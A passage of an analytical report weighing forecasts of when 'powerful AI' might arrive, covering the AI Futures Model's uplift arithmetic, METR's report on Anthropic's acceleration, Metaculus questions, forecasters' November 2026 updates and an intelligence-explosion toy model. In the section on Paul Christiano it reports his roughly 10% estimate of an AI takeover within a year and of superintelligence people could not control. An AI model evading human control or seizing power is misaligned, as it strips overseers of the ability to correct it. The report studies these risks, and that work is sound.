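The model originally estimated how much effective compute an AC would need from METR's time horizons. This was a weak basis for the estimate because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

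Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning uplift for software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time of the gain, then after t months

uplift − 1 = (u − 1) × 2^(t / d)

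Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were that uplift was 2x, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the AC arrives in May 2028.

The doubling time is the least certain of the three. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's usual trend. Treating the model as if it had arrived on trend lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

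If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. But the first survey's figure is the median answer from some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the second survey's is a geometric mean, so part of the growth could come from the change in method.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift was 1.2x in August 2026 | May 2029 |
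| Uplift was 4x in August 2026 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | February 2029 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 2 months | about 1 May 2027 |
| AC corresponds to 10x | December 2027 |
| AC corresponds to 32x | September 2028 |

The full model puts an AC at 32x uplift, but this delays it by less than four months because growth is exponential. For an AC to arrive by the start of July 2027, the gain would have to double every two and a half months. With Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift would be only a little over 5x by then. If uplift started at 4x and doubled every 3.5 months, an AC would arrive in late May 2027, leaving about five weeks before July to automate the rest of AI research and most other fields.

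A reader of the August update questioned whether any uplift, however large, shows that a company could do without its engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly and people do the rest. The engineers are then 20 times as fast, but if they left, the last 5% would never get done. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The authors think it's unrealistic that some tasks would always need people. Their view is plausible, but surveys of uplift can't show when AI will be able to do the last few tasks.

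The AI Futures Project checked the result against two other methods. One still uses time horizons. The other uses revenue, which at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The project guesses how much such a company would earn with an AC, then uses the trend to estimate when revenue will reach that level. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledged that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards views they already held.

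### How the dates moved in 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because the project had improved how it modelled the automation of research. The project's dates then began to move earlier.

| AC median as of | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
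| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project attributed the change mostly to METR's new measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

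Kokotajlo's August median is six months earlier than the date the simple calculation gives with his own inputs. In the full model, the gain in uplift doubles faster and faster as AI approaches full automation of coding. The other two authors moved the model's dates later. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes because he had done the same with the *AI 2027* model and believed events had proved him right. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

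The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and another 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave 10% by January 2027. Powerful AI by July would probably require an AC by about January, because the later stages take time. The August forecasts therefore imply a chance of roughly 10% or less for Anthropic's date. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would lower the chance further.

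### Why the November forecast was so much earlier

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In under three months, Lifland had gone from expecting automated coding in 2030 to expecting a full replacement for AI researchers in 2027.

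The main reason was METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The authors concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic works if AI gets 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Other causes account for the remaining 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2.

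A 1.7x speed-up in overall progress takes much more than a 1.7x uplift for staff. If better methods normally account for half of progress, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, with research compute unchanged, that takes about five times the labour:

2.4^(1 / 0.55) ≈ 4.9

Kokotajlo's August inputs give an uplift of about 2.5x in November, and only for coding. This is why an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x by November had less than a 4% chance even in his version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

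The authors then tried several ways of estimating when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated | late 2027 |
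| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |

Where a method has two dates, they come from different assumptions. Uplift per point gives December if staff surveys are accurate, and July if AI was contributing almost nothing a year earlier. Most of these methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. They also rely heavily on the same METR report and the same surveys of Anthropic's staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be.

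Only the first method clearly puts a SAR before July 2027, and it is hard to trust. Fewer than 4% of the runs had reached a 1.7x speed-up by November, so the February date comes from combinations of parameters that the authors had considered very unlikely. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later. They looked for the error in their original model but reached no firm conclusion.

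In a typical run that passed the first filter, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. This has some support from preliminary P-Zero Research results, which, according to Halstead, put Opus 5 level with expert humans at research taste on tasks whose results can be verified. But METR's staff judged evaluations designed by AI, and rated even the best model that autumn as only borderline. If AI's taste is still below a typical researcher's, the February date is too early.

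The 1.7x is also uncertain. If the overall speed-up is within METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, AI's part would be between 1.2x and 2.4x. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, expects research compute to have been roughly as important as AI's help, in which case AI's part of a doubling would be about 1.4x.

Tadepalli also tested the uplift against what researchers would give up to keep their AI. A 7x speed-up for each researcher would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubted that its staff would agree. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x for each researcher and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall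 progress. His figures leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full effect of AI is larger, as he acknowledged. But 40% of a team is still far less than a company would give up for an AC, which is by definition an AI worth losing all its software engineers for.

Even a SAR in early 2027 might not lead to powerful AI by July. Tadepalli pointed out that METR studied only AI research, so its report is no evidence that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly master other fields. The AI might need data that it can get only by working in those fields, such as the results of biology experiments.

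Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each step of the feedback loop separately. He now thinks a given improvement in AI adds much more research labour than he previously thought. He changed his mind only slightly about how far extra labour can speed up research when chips are limited. Progress could run at several times today's pace and then stall for lack of computing power. He considers an accelerating loop more likely than before, but says it "could still go either way". He is less confident than Lifland and colleagues, even though they used his toy model.

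### Is the world ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), from the same group, compared benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other measures with the figures in the group's scenario. They found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

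In their calculation, the scenario begins in April 2025 and automates coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the pace, this takes

21 / 0.75 = 28 months

and an AC arrives in August 2027. The scenario takes 29 months to reach the level that Greenblatt equated with powerful AI. At 75% of the pace, powerful AI would arrive in June 2028, and even at 90% it would arrive in December 2027. To make the July cut-off, the world would have to move about 7% faster than the scenario from start to finish.

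The average combines very different measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected to the February score, arguing that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted and that the 65% mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The uplift figure was low partly because the scenario's authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

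By November, AI was speeding up research more than in the scenario, after earlier speeding it up less. The authors calculated that a 1.7x speed-up was five months ahead of schedule, so the scenario would not have reached it until about April 2027. If that five-month lead held, powerful AI would arrive in April 2027 instead of September, well within Anthropic's window.

This is the most favourable reading of any of these models for Anthropic, but it compares only the speed of progress. In the scenario, AI has already automated coding by April 2027, and the following months depend on that. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, describes the rest of 2027 as an explosion from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The real companies reached a similar speed with much less capable AI, so they may still have further to go. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than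 half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours.

### Models with later dates

FutureSearch, which co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, gave the latest date of its forecasters, predicting a superhuman coder in 2032. By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts closer to that date, but they moved them earlier again after METR measured faster progress. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, extrapolated METR's measurements and gave a median of about three years to AGI, or early 2029. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing power.

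Kwa built a much simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it with two equations. The first gives the growth rate of S, the efficiency of AI software:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does half, they have twice as much time for each of the others. The last term represents how progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by about a third unless more researchers or computing power make up for it.

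The second equation determines how much AI can do:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S / E)

E is the effective compute at which AI does half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress turns into automation. Each equal step in effective compute eventually automates a constant fraction of the tasks people still do, so the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation was 2032. He deliberately chose cautious assumptions, including no separate gain from superhuman research taste. The result depends most on β and v, but he found that both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. Most runs showed research output at least 300 times as high by 2035, so the model gives little support to the view that AI will stay much as it is.

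Kwa's model implies that AI won't be running a laboratory alone in July 2027. At the midpoints of his ranges, AI did about 37% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute must grow 17-fold to raise AI's share from 50% to 73%. Kwa put the growth of effective compute at about 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, AI would do about 70% of the tasks by July 2027, and people would complete the rest 3.3 times as fast as they would without AI.

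Those inputs predate Mythos Preview and METR's study of Anthropic. But even if the exponential growth rate had been twice as high since January 2026, AI would do only about 90% of the tasks in July 2027 and reach 99% in late 2028. In July 2027, research would be moving very fast, but every project would still have to wait for people to do the remaining 10% of the tasks.

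## What do forecasters expect?

The quantitative models depend heavily on their creators' judgement, so it helps to compare them with other forecasts. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and scores their accuracy, expect general AI in about April 2030. In November 2026, several well-known researchers and writers moved their dates much earlier, but even their forecasts imply well below a 50% chance of powerful AI by mid-2027.

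### Metaculus

Metaculus has two main questions about general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets a fairly low bar, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets a higher one. The table shows the median date for each, followed by the range that holds the middle half of the probability. About 1,500 people had answered each question at the start of this period and more than 1,800 by the end.

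| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

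The median forecast for general AI moved three years later during 2025 but has since returned to almost the same date as in February 2025. The wait has therefore shrunk from 62 months to 40. The median moved seven months earlier in the six weeks after 26 October, when METR published its report on Anthropic and the AI Futures Project changed its dates. The March figure comes from a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki.

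Forecasters now give a lower chance of a very early date, though. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI before 10 October 2026. By October 2026, the date for a 25% chance had moved to March 2028. If the probability between the 25% date and the median was spread evenly, the February 2025 forecast implied about a 30% chance by July 2027. Anthropic made its forecast in March 2025, so it was less of an outlier then than it looks now.

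The forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by ten months between the winter of 2024–25 and October 2025, and over the following year it came only about six weeks closer. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus forecast of January 2026. In Metaculus's late October 2026 forecast, a quarter of the probability fell before 23 September, which was already a month in the past. Some forecasters may think an existing model qualifies, and others may not have updated their answers.

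The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In October the median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap. But the mismatch is probably due in large part to Metaculus's definition of general AI, which requires a robot.

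### How do the questions compare with powerful AI?

A single system must do four things to count as weakly general. It must pass for a person in a typed conversation, by the standard of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest. It must correctly answer 90% of a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Working from pictures of the pages, it must also score higher than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Finally, it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore every room within 100 hours of play.

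This is far easier to achieve than powerful AI. But the question also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and companies train their models on much of the internet. A model that can solve famous open problems in mathematics could fail on that technicality, which may be part of why the question is still open on Metaculus.

The requirements for general AI are stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money. It requires the system to pass a two-hour test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to identify it as an AI. The system must also control a robot well enough to build a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on exam questions from 57 subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first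 attempt.

The exam and programming requirements are well below the level of a Nobel laureate. Powerful AI might not meet the other two. As Amodei describes it, it has no body, so it might arrive years before a robot can build the car. It might also fail the conversation test because its developer trained it to admit that it is an AI. But a system could meet all four requirements and still be unable to run a research project. The median of April 2030 is therefore only loose evidence of when powerful AI will arrive, and could be too late or too early.

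Manifold's users expect general AI in 2036, six years later than Metaculus's forecasters, using the same criteria. Only 23 people had traded, and Manifold reports an average, which a few very late dates can push back. In another play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implies a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI, but only seven people took part.

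### How well do expert forecasts hold up?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, up from about five hours for the best model at the time. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because progress might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between about 15 and 40 hours.

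Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in the meantime, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

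The answer now looks likely to fall between her two guesses. METR's November results put the horizon at about a working week, doubling every 110 days. Counting from their publication on 20 November, this gives

40 × 2^(41 / 110) ≈ 52 hours

at the end of December. Counting from late September, when GPT-6 Astra was new, gives about 74. The January median was then too low by a factor of two or three, and the March guess too high by a factor of up to two. METR's new figure relies on rough estimates of how long people would take, so it could still prove either forecast right.

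Cotra was forecasting a single number less than a year ahead, but a factor of three is about six months of progress, roughly as wide as the window in Anthropic's blog post. People who forecast powerful AI also have to guess what level of ability it requires, so their errors are likely to be larger.

Cotra also doubted that time horizons would mean much beyond a few weeks. Most year-long software projects consist of many shorter pieces, which companies already divide among teams. If AI could reliably do 80-hour pieces, some copies might manage others, and together they could make continued progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But she thought it might work surprisingly often, because AI is cheap and tireless enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than human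 teams do.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a spring survey that asked 18 Anthropic researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four more gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if the researchers discussed the question further, and in August it concluded that AI could not yet replace its research staff.

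Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends continued, or in one to two if progress was accelerating. He thought it was too early to tell which, and listed signs to watch for over the following months. One was whether the next models would also be above the trend, and on Anthropic's index they were. Another was whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. By November, Patel was asking why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. The evidence for Todd's one-to-two-year forecast is stronger than it was in the spring, but mixed.

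### Who changed their minds in November?

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led many people to reconsider their forecast dates, though they were often forecasting different events. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several milestones that people call by the same name, from AI taking over AI research to AI visibly taking over the world.

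#### Paul Christiano

Christiano gave one of the most alarming forecasts. He runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he spoke as a private citizen. In an interview on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%, or significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

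His standard is higher than Amodei's, so he must think powerful AI is at least as likely to arrive by November 2027 as AI that meets his own standard. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR's finding and hundreds of AI results in mathematics within about a month had changed his view.

#### Dwarkesh Patel

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also gave mathematics as a major reason for shortening his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year" (2027).

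He argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians care most about new theories, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. It can measure that, for example by checking how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Progress in AI has also needed little new theory, so an AI that keeps combining known ideas could find a great many improvements.

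He also cites company figures. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of AI a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

Some readers objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that there are good general measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He and a student had also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

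This is a good argument that AI can automate much of AI research, but it doesn't make early 2027 likely. Full-scale training runs are still too expensive to repeat until one works. Patel also thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything and still can't do his video editor's job. He imagines automated research compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. That year would have to have started by the summer of 2026 to end by July 2027.

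#### Zvi Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody had slowed development down. He is slightly less confident than Lifland and colleagues, who think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027.

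He thought the METR report should have changed people's minds less than it did, because the companies had been describing their acceleration for months. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when superintelligence arrives, so he wanted plans that work whether it comes in 2027 or later.

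### Who remains sceptical?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) on 27 November. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify more, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

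Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives it a real chance of happening in the 2020s. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. A system that could beat any Steam game would have little trouble with the Atari game in Metaculus' easier question.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He doubted how much of the acceleration came from AI, and he also pointed to Google DeepMind. Its public models had fallen well behind by the spring, but its newest ones were competitive again, even though the company reported much less acceleration from AI than METR found at Anthropic. He argued that if better internal models were now the key to progress, the leaders should have pulled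 further ahead. He acknowledged that Google might still be behind on unreleased models, and it also has a great many chips.

He suspected that the way Anthropic asked about uplift also inflated the answers. Someone might readily claim to be 12 times as productive but would hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive, which is the same thing.

Others had given reasons for doubt before METR's report. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to hand AI every task they can specify and keep the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. Software companies that now have AI write nearly all their code still need engineers, and he expects AI research to go the same way. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run huge numbers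 of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

These arguments are stronger against powerful AI arriving by July 2027 than against it ever arriving. METR found that AI's evaluation designs improved from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, so the work left to people may shrink quickly. But for Anthropic's date to be right, that work would have to disappear in most fields within seven months.

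### How much chance does this leave for mid-2027?

Greenblatt answered this question directly in 2025, when he gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. Most of the others chose different milestones and later dates, so their answers have to be inferred. Suppose someone gives an event probability P within T days, and 1 July 2027 is t days away. If the event is equally likely on any day, its chance by July is

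P × t / T

If it becomes steadily more likely as AI improves, the chance is

P × (t / T)²

| Forecaster | Stated forecast | By July 2027, equally likely each day | By July 2027, increasingly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 | 20% to 36% | 11% to 20% |
| Christiano | 1/3 for superintelligence by mid-November 2027 | 21% | 13% |
| Mowshowitz | under 50% for a SAR in 2027 (taken as 45%) | 22% | 11% |
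| Metaculus, October 2026 | 25% for general AI by late March 2028 | 12% | 6% |
| Erdil | 10% to 20% for a software-only singularity within three years | 2% to 4% | under 1% |

The last column is more realistic, because AI still has several stages to get through. The figures also need adjusting because the forecasts are for different milestones. Christiano's is for superintelligence, which is harder to reach than powerful AI, so it may imply 15% to 25% for powerful AI. Mowshowitz's is for SAR, which is easier to reach and might still need months to master other fields, so something like 5% to 10% seems fair for him. Patel and Tadepalli gave no probabilities, but Patel's timetable makes July unlikely, and Tadepalli would presumably give a lower probability still.

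Even the highest figure in the table is below the 50% that Greenblatt took Anthropic to mean. The forecasts also differ more than their dates suggest. Powerful AI by July is a very serious possibility under Christiano's forecast but almost negligible under Erdil's.

The higher estimates rely on the same METR report, most of whose key evidence is secret, and on the same run of results in mathematics, so they are not independent. The forecasters also work together. Patel wrote much of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's article about the METR report. Christiano, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so the chance that powerful AI arrives by July is lower than their figures imply.

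## Could progress still jump by mid-2027?

As of 5 December 2026, just under seven months remain before Greenblatt's cut-off at the start of July 2027. AI still can't run a laboratory's research or do most office jobs unaided, and seven more months at the current pace probably won't change that. Anthropic's date therefore depends on a jump in progress. The jump could come from AI speeding up its own development, from models the companies haven't released, or from a discovery that makes AI much easier to improve.

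### Research that speeds itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Progress could then come only from better software, which includes training methods and data as well as code.

Their toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Each paper stands for a bit of progress, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient. The same chips can now run two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month. The next doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many more papers it takes.

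| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Time | Papers needed (explosion) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so progress slows down. In the explosion, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers, so it needs only three quarters of the time. All the doublings together then take

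2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Efficiency can't really become infinite after eight months, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process earlier.

Eth and Davidson express the balance as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. They compared past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1.

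Whether powerful AI arrives by Anthropic's date depends less on r than on when the process starts. Eth and Davidson guessed that software might double every month or two once AI took over the research. The next table shows what would happen if AI took over on 1 March 2027 and the first doubling took a month. The last column converts the gain into progress at the pace of early 2025, which Eth and Davidson estimated very roughly at 30-fold a year.

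| r | Each doubling takes | Doublings by 1 July | Worth, at the early-2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | almost 3 | 7 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 4 | 10 months |
| 1.3 | 15% less time than the last | almost 6 | 14 months |

If AI takes over in May instead, any of these values allows only about two doublings by July, equal to about five months of progress.

A weaker version of the loop, with people still in it, is already running. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace. If that continues, the remaining seven months will bring as much progress as fourteen months did at the old pace. If the pace rises evenly from two to four times the old one by July, they will bring about twenty months' worth.

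Davidson's reasons for now thinking an explosion more likely don't depend entirely on METR's guess about AI's role. If AI added little research labour, and neither hiring nor growth in computing power for experiments sped up, then progress must have doubled because the same research effort produced more than before. That would strengthen a different part of the loop.

### What the companies haven't released

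AI companies use their strongest models for months before outsiders see them, and they run them on a much larger scale. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that the companies use 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A company could therefore get results from its AI that outsiders wouldn't think possible.

A hidden jump in progress is less likely at Anthropic, because METR's estimate already includes the company's unreleased models up to the end of October. Any such jump would have to be at another company or have happened in the few weeks since.

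Scores on CoBench, Anthropic's test of diagnosing research problems, suggest a more hopeful date. A straight line through the scores of Mythos Preview and the unreleased July model reaches the level for replacing research staff in late April 2027. If the number of problems solved per failure grows exponentially instead, the date is July 2027. But Mythos 5, which came out between those two models, scored lower than both, so much of the apparent improvement could be noise. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of the year, which is too late.

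### A breakthrough

In Redwood Research's analysis of the forecast, Greenblatt put the rate of trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI software engineering at about one a decade. If they are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−t / 10)

The chance of a breakthrough in the 208 days left is about 5.5%. If turning the new idea into a working system takes three months, the breakthrough has to come by the end of March, and the chance falls to about 3%. Greenblatt expected even a large breakthrough to raise progress gradually, because a new kind of training usually needs new data and a lot of trial and error.

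The rate of one jump a decade is an impression from very few cases, and the true rate could easily be two or three times as high. Greenblatt gave a reason to expect the rate to fall. As a field grows, its progress comes from more separate advances, so a single one is less likely to change the trend. He added that this may not hold if a few discoveries matter far more than the rest.

AI could also make breakthroughs more frequent. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Patel describes an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented it two years earlier because most of the parts already existed. AI is very good at combining known ideas, as its results in mathematics show, and it can try far more combinations than people. If this tripled the rate of breakthroughs, the chance of one by the end of March would be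 about 9%. Even if one came by then, it might not be large enough to produce powerful AI by July.

### Why a tenfold gain for engineers shrinks

Greenblatt estimated that if AI made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 45 go on writing code, 20 on choosing ideas and interpreting results, and 35 on waiting for experiments. With coding ten times as fast, the project takes

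4.5 + 20 + 35 = 59.5 days

so the team finishes projects about 1.7 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 55 days. If AI also did all the thinking instantly, the experiments would still take 35, and the team would be less than three times as fast as before.

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time, because factories still had to produce the uranium and plutonium.

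But when code is quick to write, people can adapt by testing an idea on a small model first, or by checking an expensive experiment more carefully before starting it. The other parts of the project then take less time too, so the simple calculation somewhat understates the gain.

The evidence from 2026 has weakened Greenblatt's conclusion more than his arithmetic. He expected a 1.7x speed-up from engineers working ten times as fast, and Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of that size to AI. If Anthropic's staff work about 12 times as fast, as they say, his arithmetic was good but AI reached that level much sooner than he thought likely. If they are exaggerating, a smaller gain for researchers has produced more progress than he expected.

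Extra computing power for experiments could also explain part of the difference. Tadepalli calculates that twice as much as the trend predicts would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If so, a jump by July would depend partly on how quickly Anthropic could get more chips.

### Experiments need chips and time

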